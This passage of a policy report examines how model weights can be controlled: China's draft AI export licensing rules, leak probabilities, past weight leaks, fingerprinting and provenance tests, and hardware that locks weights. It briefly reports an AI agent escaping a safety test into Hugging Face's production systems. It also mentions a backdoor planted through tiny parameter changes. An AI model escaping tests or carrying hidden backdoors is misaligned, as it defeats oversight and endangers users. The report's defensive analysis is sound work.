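The parameter test covers more because of how Chinese laboratories build their models. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that about 95 billion of them are active at a time. To reach the compute threshold, Alibaba would have to train it on

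10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

tokens, or about 175 trillion. If the model used all its parameters for every token, 7 trillion tokens would be enough. Counting total parameters brings in large models that the compute test misses.

According to ChinaTalk, four Chinese models had crossed the two-trillion-parameter line by October 20: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba said in September that it planned more models, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But a laboratory could avoid the licence by limiting its model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

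The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. ChinaTalk reports that a model could qualify through its overall performance, skill at a specialised task, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft's list of criteria is open-ended. The ministries have not named a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A small model that ranked tenth in the world for safety could apparently need a licence on that ground alone. Unlike fixed numbers, the test won't go out of date as models improve. But it makes it harder for developers to know whether a transfer will need a licence, because a model ranked twelfth when the contract is signed might be ninth when the weights are delivered.

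Another entry, which could affect fine-tuned models, covers models that companies offer as a service after training them on "important data". The Straits Times describes this as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that such a model could need a licence even if the data never leaves China. The draft makes an exception if important data is no more than 0.1% of the training data, but the developer must also show, among other things, that the model does not reproduce it. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the 0.1% limit would allow 10 billion tokens of important data. A fine-tuning set is far smaller, and a specialist company might fill most of it with sensitive records. If officials measured the share within the fine-tuning data alone, a model could be exportable without a licence before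 fine-tuning but need one afterwards.

The ministries took comments until November 15. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on December 3, still calls the list a proposal, and no final version had been reported by then. The duty to register lasts until the final list takes effect. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that which activities exporters must register remains unsettled.

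### When a licence becomes a notice

Whether a developer would need an ordinary licence also depends on how it supplies the model. The commerce ministry told reporters on October 16 that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China abroad. The table applies this test to a model that meets one of the draft's thresholds for large models.

| How foreign users get the model | Treatment under the draft |
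|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website run from China | No export licence |
| As a "lightweight" version on their own devices | No export licence, but the term has no definition |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence, if officials consider the risks controllable |
| As weights delivered to one customer | Ordinary export licence |
| By downloading a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
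| By downloading weights that are already public | No export licence |

The location of the servers matters even if users never receive the weights. A Chinese developer could serve users in London from computers in Shanghai without a licence, but copying the model to a data centre in Frankfurt to make the service faster would be an export.

An automatic licence is close to a duty to notify. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, paraphrases the ministry as saying that exports under such a licence could proceed upon registration. The government has not defined who qualifies or how it would handle applications. Officials who set the conditions for an automatic licence could also tighten them later, and by then developers would be used to filing before every release.

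The draft is stricter about private supply than about publication. A Chinese developer that wanted to give a restricted model to the London bank alone would need a letter of intent from the authorities before serious negotiations, and then an export licence. It would probably get an automatic licence to publish the same weights worldwide. This makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous model from the wrong people, but more sense if the government wants Chinese open models to spread, as it says it does, and worries more about companies privately selling valuable technology to foreign rivals. The American rule of January 2025 had a similar gap.

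The exemption for technology already in the public domain also encourages early release. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, so anyone may keep sharing its weights even though the model has more than two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk notes that other laboratories have an incentive to release their largest models before the final list takes effect. Rushed releases would work against the control's safety purpose. Automatic licensing may reduce the incentive, since a developer that trusts the promise of quick approval has less reason to rush.

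### Reports after the transfer

Under China's separate rules for dual-use goods, an exporter's duties continue after it receives a licence. If the end user or intended use changes, the exporter must immediately stop exporting, report the change and go through a new check, according to Mondaq's *Adapting To Change*. Stopping exports is effective when a machine is delivered in several shipments, but an exporter that has already sent a model's weights can withhold only future versions.

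Akin notes that the AI list does not belong to the dual-use system, so this duty would not automatically apply to a model on it. None of the current registration triggers clearly covers a foreign recipient that passes a model to another foreign company. If the London bank's model came from a Chinese developer, the register might show the bank's name, Britain as the destination and loan reports as the purpose, but it would not show the contractor or the Singapore affiliate. The commerce ministry could use its power to add triggers, but it would then have to get the information from the developer, which would know only what the bank had told it.

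Reports after a transfer help most when someone can still limit the damage. Suppose thieves copy a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A government that learns of the theft within hours can warn hospitals and power companies, and software makers can rush out fixes before attackers use the model, even though the government can't recover the file. A report six months later would be useful mainly for prosecution and the historical record. Governments may also want to notify each other. China and the United States were making progress in October on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

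Every kind of notice depends on the sender's honesty unless the recipient of the notice has another way to discover the transfer. China's register is probably most complete for open releases, because officials can see when a laboratory posts a new model and check whether it filed. But officials could have learned about those transfers without a register. A private delivery of weights over an encrypted connection leaves no public trace, and a company selling to a buyer it should have refused is the least likely to report it. Officials could estimate how much is missing by checking how many of the private transfers they discover in other ways, such as through lawsuits or tax audits, were on the register.

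Even an incomplete register has some use in enforcement. Officials may have to prove what a company knew about the buyer to punish it for supplying a foreign weapons programme, but they can punish it for failing to register by showing only that the transfer took place and that the form is missing. A false entry is also evidence that the company had something to hide. Officials still have to find the transfer first, and a longer form would not help them do that.

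## Copying, tracing and locking model weights

A company can leave a transfer off a register and hope that nobody notices, because copying a model leaves nothing missing. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, can move it in

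16 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits a second would need almost two days. A portable disk that holds the whole file fits in a pocket.

Nobody can recall model weights after a leak or an open release. A licensee that has guarded the file for years can permanently lose control of it in half an hour. The harm shrinks as newer models overtake the leaked one, but that depends on how fast the field moves, and the developer can do little to speed it up.

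### The odds with many licensees

Each new licensee is another place from which the file can escape. If each of n licensees has the same chance p of leaking the model in a year, and the leaks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 licensees has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. Over five years it rises to 92%. These inputs are illustrative, since a real leak rate would be very hard to measure. The table shows how the result changes with them.

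| Licensees | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that wants 50 licensees and at most a 5% chance of a leak each year therefore needs each licensee's annual risk to be about 0.1%, a tenth of the assumed 1%.

Real licensees are not independent. They may all download the weights from the same platform or run them with the same software, so one flaw could expose them all. Shivam describes, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a safety test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which stores weights for thousands of developers. Suppose half of each licensee's 1% risk comes from a shared flaw. The chance of at least one leak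 falls to 1 − 0.995^51, about 23%, because the leaks tend to happen in the same year. If the whole risk were shared, the chance would be only 1%. Since one leak is enough to end the secrecy, a developer would prefer its licensees' failures to coincide. In practice, though, a shared platform probably adds a new risk without removing the old ones, which raises the total.

Counting companies may also understate the risk, because many people at each company could leak the files. After outsiders got into Claude Mythos in April 2026, David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 2,000 people each had a one-in-5,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 33%. Anthropic could cut off the outsiders' access, but if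 an employee leaked the weights, the damage would be permanent.

### Leaks of LLaMA, Miqu and SDXL

Meta released LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023 to researchers whom it approved case by case. The largest of the four versions had 65 billion parameters. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan in March, and copies spread through torrents, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other. Someone also asked Meta, through its GitHub page, to add the torrent link. Meta did not identify the leaker in its statement, but it acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

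Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. This was harsh but largely right, because the approval process now restricted only people who chose to follow it. U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that June to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and with what technical safeguards against onward sharing. The answers would have helped outsiders roughly estimate n and p in the formula. The senators also called the leak predictable and said Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread.

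The second leak certainly came from an authorised recipient. Around January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. Testers noticed that it did almost as well as GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. He said the file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

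Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. He did not demand a takedown, but left a comment on the leaker's page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to remove the model. About a year later, Hugging Face's *miqu-1-70b* page still listed all three files, the smallest 25.5 gigabytes. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had already improved on the model. The publicity may have helped the company, since the leak showed that an old Mistral model was better than most people had thought.

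Between these two cases, an image model, SDXL 0.9, leaked. Stability AI had offered it for research only and asked researchers to apply with an academic email address. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, reported that the weights had reached torrent sites while testers had early access, along with malicious files disguised as SDXL. Stability AI was about to release the next version openly but still asked for removals. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, multimodalart, told one uploader that a repository would stay private until the leaked model was gone, and the uploader deleted the folder.

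These cases are a poor basis for estimating today's leak rate. All three developers were giving early copies to people they barely supervised, and none of the models was worth as much as a leading model is now. A bank with a signed contract and a capped internet connection should be less likely to leak a model. But these leaks are known only because the leakers posted the files publicly, and an employee who sold a copy to one buyer would have a strong reason to keep the sale secret.

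### When a copy stops being the same file

The leaked Mistral model was altered both before and immediately after it became public. Miqu Dev's three files were quantised, which means that they stored each weight with fewer bits than the original. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. The largest leaked file was 48.8 gigabytes, or roughly 5.6 bits per weight, and the smallest used about 2.9 bits per weight. Another user converted the weights back to a 16-bit format. This could not restore the precision lost in quantisation, but it made the model much easier to train further and to combine with others.

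Others did both. The card for *miquliz-120b-GGUF* on Hugging Face describes a model made by alternating groups of layers from the leaked Mistral model with groups from another model. A layer is one stage of a model's calculations. The sequence starts with the first 16 layers of the Mistral model, then layers 8 to 24 of the other, and continues to a total of 137 layers, 76 of them Mistral's. The maker warned users that the model was "based on a leaked asset" and had no licence. Another Hugging Face user fine-tuned the converted model and waived copyright in the changes, although the download also contained Mistral's part of the model.

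It is hard to say at what point such a file stops being Mistral's model. Hashes don't help, because each of these versions has a different one. The proportion of original layers is not much better as a test, because a merge that averages the weights of two models leaves no layer that belongs to either. Behaviour is a poor guide too. Microsoft and Nvidia, whose joint guidance is the subject of Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), point out that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's safeguards without much affecting how well it does its tasks. In one experiment the article describes, researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, so a model can have almost the same weights as the original and still be dangerously different in use.

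The companies recommend that developers sign their files cryptographically so that recipients can check that a download matches what the developer published. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is," they write in their paper. Signatures protect honest recipients against tampering, but they do little to help a developer find a stolen copy, because the thief can leave the signature off.

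The descriptions that people attach to their models are often blank, so a developer may be unable to trace the re-use of its model through them. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the fields for licence and for method of re-use were empty. They then tried to fill in the missing information from each model's configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to load the model. People who fine-tune or quantise a model tend to add and remove particular settings, so the names of the settings are a clue to how the model was changed.

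This raised the number of traceable chains of re-use from 31,795 to 131,788, so about three-quarters of these chains had previously been hidden. The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%, so undocumented models seem about as prone to conflicts as documented ones, though they are harder to trace. The method suits cases where someone forgot to record a model's history. It infers that history from a text file that anyone can edit, so a developer that suspects deliberate concealment has to examine the model itself.

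### Planted fingerprints

A model fingerprint is a detectable trait that shows which model a copy or derivative came from. To plant one, a developer trains the model to give an odd, secret answer to an odd, secret question. If a suspect model gives the same answer, the developer has good reason to think it came from the developer's model. Mistral marks each customer's copy separately, and a developer could use fingerprints to do this by planting a different answer in each copy.

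The secret answer has to be long enough that a search across many models is unlikely to find a match by chance. Suppose each of 50 customers gets a copy with its own eight-digit number. An unrelated model that answered with random digits would match any given number once in 100 million tries on average. But Hugging Face hosts over two million models, and checking them all for any of the 50 numbers means about 100 million comparisons, so the developer should expect about one match by chance. With twelve digits, the expected number of chance matches falls to about one in 10,000.

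The fingerprint also has to survive any changes the next person makes to the model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) presents a system that generates the fingerprint's weights from a text instruction, which would make it easier to mark many copies. Most marked models kept the fingerprint almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. The fingerprint also worked after quantisation. Both tests cover ordinary changes, whether or not the person making them hopes to remove the fingerprint. They are weaker evidence that it would survive someone who knows how the system works and sets out to remove it.

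The developer also has to plant the mark before delivering the model. It can't use this method on a leaked copy of a model it never marked, or to find out which downloader broke the licence if it published the same open weights for everyone.

### Traits that training leaves behind

Other tests look for traits that a model already has. The most direct ones compare weights. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the weights of one model and b₁, b₂, b₃ are those of another in the same order, their cosine similarity is

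cos θ = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Identical models score 1. Two unrelated lists of 7 billion random numbers centred on zero would typically score about 0.00001 above or below zero, because the products mostly cancel out. Real weights are less random than that, but related models still usually score much higher than unrelated ones. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy normally stays close to the original.

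The two lists no longer line up if someone prunes the model, which means deleting the parts that contribute least. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several fingerprints on models that other people had made from Llama-2-7b by pruning it, training the smaller model further and then fine-tuning it on conversations. PCS, a fingerprint based directly on the parameters, lost almost all its similarity after pruning. ICS, which uses combinations of weights designed to withstand rearrangement, scored below 0.58 in every case. Methods that compare the models' internal responses to the same text did better, though their scores varied a lot between derivatives. The paper's own method, TrFP, tracks how those responses develop as text moves through the model, and it scored close to 1 on every fine-tuned model. Researchers tend to test their own method where it does well,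 so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Comparing two models' weights can show that they are related but not which came first, because the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two developers each fine-tune the same parent, and their changes are equally large and have nothing in common. Measured from the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine between them is 0. Measured from one child, the directions to the parent and the other child are only 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is about 0.71. An investigator with two disputed models and a third as a witness can therefore measure, from each disputed model, the angle between the other two models. The disputed model with the narrower angle is probably the child.

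In real model families, the changes to the weights overlap because developers often fine-tune on similar data. If the cosine between the two sets of changes reached 0.5, the three models would be equally far from one another and the test would show nothing. The test needs no extra training, and at lower cosines it could settle a dispute in which each side says that the other copied.

All of these comparisons require the suspect model's weights, but a thief who offers the model through an API gives investigators only text. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the usual situation as one in which the owner knows everything about its own model and almost nothing about the suspect. *Stemma* (2026) works under these conditions by using the owner's access to its model's next-token scores to construct questions, then judging the suspect by its written answers. It assumes that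 nobody has adapted the suspect to detect the questions or alter its replies. That assumption probably holds for a company that found the model on the internet and put it in a product, but it might not hold for one that knew it was using stolen weights.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) fingerprints models by their internal activity when they refuse dangerous requests. This activity differs in a characteristic way from their activity when they answer, and derivatives tend to inherit the difference. The method identified the origin of 76 derivative models with high accuracy and still worked after quantisation, fine-tuning and merging. It was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. This weakness matters because a developer worried about misuse most wants to trace the copies whose safeguards someone has removed.

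### Testing ancestry by the order of training

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model has been copied or used. In the paper, Alice trains an open-weight model and wants to know whether Bob's model or text comes from it. Developers shuffle their training examples before they start, and models memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones. Alice therefore tests whether Bob's model predicts her examples better the later they appeared in her training run.

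If Bob trained his model independently, he may well have used many of the same documents as Alice, since developers commonly train on the public internet. But he could not have known the random order in which she used them, so any link between that order and his model's memory would be due to chance. To estimate how likely such a link is, Alice could, for example, reshuffle her list 10,000 times and count how often a shuffled order fits Bob's model at least as well as the true one. If that happened three times, the chance that an unrelated model would fit the true order so well would be about 4 in 10,000.

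A similarity score comes with no such figure, so a lawyer can always ask whether 0.6 is high for two models with the same design and much the same data. The answer depends on which other models the expert chose for comparison. Alice's test avoids this argument because she shuffled the training order herself. It also needs no planted mark, so it works on models that are already public. However, she must keep an exact record of her training order, and she would have to persuade a court that she had not invented it afterwards. A developer could help prove this by depositing a hash of the record before release.

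### What a match proves

Error rates matter more in a search than in a single test. Suppose a fingerprint wrongly matches one in 1,000 unrelated models. A developer who runs it on all two million models on Hugging Face to find five stolen copies will get about 2,000 false matches along with the five. A match is much stronger evidence if the developer already had a reason to suspect that model, for instance because it appeared a week after a former customer hired a new engineer. A sensible investigator first uses a test that takes little compute to rule out most models, then runs a stricter, unrelated test on the rest.

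Merged models complicate this because they have several true ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a set of likely ancestors instead of a single name, and lets the investigator choose in advance how confident to be that the set contains every true ancestor. For miquliz, a good set would include both models merged to make it. It might also include Meta's Llama 2, from which Mistral trained its model. A match with Llama 2 alone would not be evidence of a leak, because Meta allowed people to build on it.

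Even a perfect match shows only where the weights came from. Whether the person using them broke a promise depends on how they got the file. A mark unique to the London bank's copy would show that the file came from the bank, but an employee, the contractor or a burglar could have taken it. The tests are also of little use against distillation, because the student model has its own weights.

### Weights that run only in protected hardware

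Tracing begins after the developer has lost control of the file. A developer can instead try to give customers a model they can run but can't read. This is normally impossible because, while a model is working, its weights and the user's questions sit unencrypted in the computer's memory, where the machine's operator can read them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains this problem and studies a mode in which recent Intel and Nvidia processors prevent the operator from reading them.

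Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists two main properties of such an environment. Isolation means other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't see inside. Remote attestation means someone elsewhere can check a signed statement about which program is running inside the environment.

In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that combines these for model weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. If the hypothetical developer used it with the London bank, the bank would receive an encrypted file that was useless by itself. Each time the bank started the model, the protected program would request a single-use challenge from a key broker, a server that releases keys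 on the developer's conditions. The processor would return a signed statement containing the challenge, a measurement of the program and a temporary key for receiving secrets. The broker would check the signature, the certificates behind it and whether they had been revoked. It would then seal the decryption key so that only that launch of the program could open it. If the bank had altered the program, the measurement would not match and the broker would send nothing.

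The single-use challenge prevents the bank from recording one good answer and replaying it later from another machine. A copied file is useless without the key, so the contractor's friend could post all 2 terabytes online without doing harm. The bank could fine-tune the model only if the approved program had a function for it. The fine-tuned version could then stay encrypted under the same conditions, which would remove much of the difficulty of registering new versions.

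### What the developer has to trust

The developer must still trust the chip maker, which certifies the hardware; the program inside the protected area, which handles the readable weights and could leak them through a bug; and whoever runs the key broker. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature can't show whether it came from a genuine processor or from an attacker who has extracted that processor's signing key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind.

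Physical attacks are a bigger problem for model licensing than for these chips' main use. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the designers set out to protect against hostile software, and the trend has been to accept less resistance to physical attack in return for speed. That trade-off is reasonable if a hospital rents a machine from a large cloud company and wants to keep patient records from the company's software. OPAQUE's chief platform officer said that the new standard "protects the model from the customer", but a customer that receives a developer's weights has the machine in its own building and can try to attack it physically.

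Sources also disagree on whether the weights stay encrypted in the graphics processor's memory. The Blackwell benchmark says they do. *CloakLM* (2026) says they are readable there, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. In that account, the hardware encrypts data moving between chips but protects the weights in memory by controlling who may read them. A developer should check with the manufacturer how the exact model of chip works before relying on either description.

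Having another company host the machine can reduce the physical risk. If the bank ran the model in a cloud company's data centre, it would have no access to the hardware, and the cloud company would have no easy way into the protected area. Stealing the weights would then probably take an insider at the cloud company or a flaw in the software. But some customers ask for the weights because they want to own the machines.

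The standard is also very new. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors in two commercial clouds. Pogorelec found that the public demonstration only runs the broker and the model's program in one ordinary process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but the suite skips the graphics processor's cryptographic verification. A developer would have to test the machine it planned to use.

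### Speed and expiring keys

The slowdown seems modest for most uses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that it is under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. A bank that needed 100 processors for the smaller model would need about 108. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the central processor and the graphics processor, and a larger model does more calculation for each piece of data moved. The Blackwell benchmark likewise reports nearly normal speed after changes to software and settings.

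Protected mode may slow busy services more. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports a substantial loss of throughput when a machine handles many requests together, because the encrypted connection fills up. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) therefore measures how much spare capacity an operator should reserve before delays begin to climb. It also cites earlier work in which switching between models took longer in protected mode. Bank staff using a tool that drafts loan reports would probably not notice the delays, but users of a public chatbot might. These figures are for known models on rented machines, and none includes the wages of the people who keep a key broker running day and night. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) still considered such hardware the only practical way to protect a model in use, since the purely mathematical alternatives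 were far slower.

Protected hardware also lets the developer enforce the end of a licence. Under OPAQUE's standard, the developer can withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. The broker issues a key for each launch, so refusing the next request would stop the model from restarting. To stop a model that is already running, the approved program would have to request a new key at intervals, say every 24 hours, and erase the weights from memory if it did not receive one. Because the bank's copies would stop working, the developer would no longer need to trust that the bank had deleted them all.

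The renewal interval is a trade-off between limiting a thief's use of the model and keeping it available to the bank. With a 24-hour key, a thief who stole a whole working machine could use it for at most a day, unless they broke the hardware's protections. But if the broker failed for more than a day, or a government ordered the developer to cut off foreigners, as happened with Fable 5, the bank's loan reports would stop. A 90-day key would keep the reports running through most emergencies but give a thief up to three months. The enterprises and governments that Pogorelec describes want frontier models on infrastructure they control, and some of them are unlikely to accept a model that stops when a foreign company declines to renew its key.

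## Comparison with controls on arms, nuclear material and chips

A key broker that can stop a licensed model from restarting gives the developer the kind of leverage that arms suppliers have long had through their control of spare parts, without which a missile launcher eventually stops working. Governments have limited the onward transfer of weapons and nuclear material for decades, and have tried to do the same with AI chips for a few years. The success of these controls does not depend only on the goods being physical, so controls on files are not necessarily weaker. Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand AI chips into China by the end of 2025, while Germany accepted Switzerland's refusal to let it pass on ammunition that it already held.

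The table compares arms, nuclear material and chips with weights that a developer supplies privately and with a hosted model. It leaves out published weights, which nobody can count or recall.

| | Arms | Nuclear material | AI chips | Private weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a transfer | Giving the item to a new holder | Giving the material to a new holder or country | Shipping or reselling the chip | Giving someone a copy | Sharing access, though export law is unsettled |
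| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by serial number | Yes, by weight, with some error | Yes, by serial number | Only the copies they know about | The provider holds every copy |
| Does a loss show? | At the next inventory | When the books don't balance | At the next inspection, unless someone fakes the labels | Usually not | Odd use may show in the logs |
| Inspection after delivery | Yearly for the most sensitive American arms | Regular, under international agreements | Occasional | If the contract allows it | The provider can monitor use continuously |
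| Recall | Rarely practical | A legal right in some agreements | Rarely practical | Only with expiring keys | Immediate |
| Supplier's hold | Spare parts and repairs | Fresh fuel | Support and newer chips | Newer versions | Complete |
| Products built from it | Often still controlled | Controlled, including new plutonium | Mostly free | Depends on the contract | Contract limits use of the answers |
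| How fast its value fades | Over decades | Hardly at all | Over several years | Often within a year or two | Often within a year or two |

### Taking stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, checks a plant's plutonium much as an accountant checks a till. The material unaccounted for over a given period is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

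A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 545 kg has 5 kg unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors would want an explanation. The same accounting would show nothing missing if someone copied an AI model, because the original stays in place.

Even plutonium is hard to count exactly. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, its records alone can't rule out a loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. Limits on outgoing network traffic serve a similar purpose for AI models.

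Under Golden Sentry, the US Defense Department's programme for monitoring arms supplied by the government, officials check the serial number of each of the most sensitive items and the security of their storage every year. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes an official who looked at the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering. Another inventory check found that some night-vision devices were missing. Germany and Switzerland also reserve the right to inspect some of the weapons they sell.

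### What arms inspectors find

American companies can sell arms abroad under a State Department licence, and the department checks on the buyers through a programme called Blue Lantern. In the 2025 fiscal year it started more than 390 checks in 82 countries. It closed about 350 and judged 27% of those unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

Suspicious cases are overrepresented because officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose what to check. An unfavourable result can also mean only that a buyer refused to cooperate, so the figure does not show that a quarter of these arms went astray. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavourable result, with 55 cases. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about the buyer or thought the buyer unreliable, in 20 they could not confirm the order or its arrival, and in nine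 they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Only five involved a lack of secure storage. Most of these problems concern the buyer rather than the weapon, so a developer could check for them just as easily in a company that wanted to license a model.

Inspections become much harder in wartime. As of November 2024, the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the specially monitored arms it had supplied to Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza (Noury, 2025). Officials could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into action.

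The Pentagon has found no credible evidence of illicit diversion in Ukraine, according to the *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), which USAID OIG prepares with other government watchdogs. That is encouraging, given that the United States has committed more than $68 billion in aid. But equipment that Russia captures does not count as diverted, some American staff are not allowed to travel close to the front, and Ukraine can count some of its weapons itself and report the results. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG, also found that paperwork was often missing or incomplete for American arms that third countries had passed on to Ukraine, so onward transfer was a weak point even in a closely monitored programme.

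Agencies can find a possible violation and still not act on it. GAO found that the Defense Department was tracking 158 incidents in February 2025, but that the State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. One of them concerned the alleged transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, and the official responsible for the case could not remember it.

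GAO also looked closely at 12 incidents in 12 countries. While those cases were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the same countries. Suppliers usually threaten to cut off a buyer that breaks a transfer promise, but the threat is weak if the supplier badly wants the next sale. A developer would be in the same position if its largest licensee had been careless with the model's weights.

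Golden Sentry is even weaker at controlling re-use. GAO found in 2022 that the programme's checks were not designed to detect whether a country was using weapons for an unauthorised purpose.

### Swiss ammunition for Ukraine

Switzerland generally requires buyers of its arms to promise not to pass them on without its consent, as DW's *Is it time for Switzerland to rethink its neutrality?* (2022) explains. In 2022 Germany asked to send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank, and Denmark asked to send 22 Swiss-made armoured vehicles. The Swiss government refused both requests on June 3, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022). Swiss law forbids arms exports to a country involved in an international armed conflict, and the law of neutrality required Switzerland to treat Russia and Ukraine alike.

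Germany's defence minister asked again about the ammunition in October 2022, and Switzerland again refused to allow its transfer to Ukraine (Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research, *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine*, 2022). The Swiss government reconsidered its policy in March 2023 and kept it (Swiss Federal Council, *Ukraine*, 2023).

Switzerland could not physically stop Germany from sending the ammunition on. Germany kept asking for permission, presumably because it had made a promise to a neighbour and wanted other countries to keep their promises to Germany. The hypothetical London bank has similar reasons to keep its word to a developer, since it has a reputation to protect and will want the next model. This kind of restraint works as well for a file as for ammunition, as long as the holder is easy to identify and expects to do business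 again. It doesn't restrain a disgruntled employee, who might steal a few rounds from a depot but could take an entire model.

European partners also warned that they might stop buying Swiss arms if they could not pass them on in a crisis, according to Fakti's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports*, a Bulgarian news report. On November 29, 2026, 54.3% of Swiss voters approved looser rules for arms exports to 36 mostly Western countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026) reports that those countries will no longer have to promise not to send the weapons to conflict zones. Fakti adds that the government can still demand the promise for reasons of neutrality, foreign policy or security, and that Swiss weapons still cannot be sent to Ukraine, directly or indirectly. A request like Germany's might therefore fail again.

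AI developers face the same trade-off. A right to refuse onward transfers is useful only if the supplier sometimes uses it, but each refusal gives customers a reason to look for a supplier with fewer conditions. For AI models, that supplier may offer open weights for free.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

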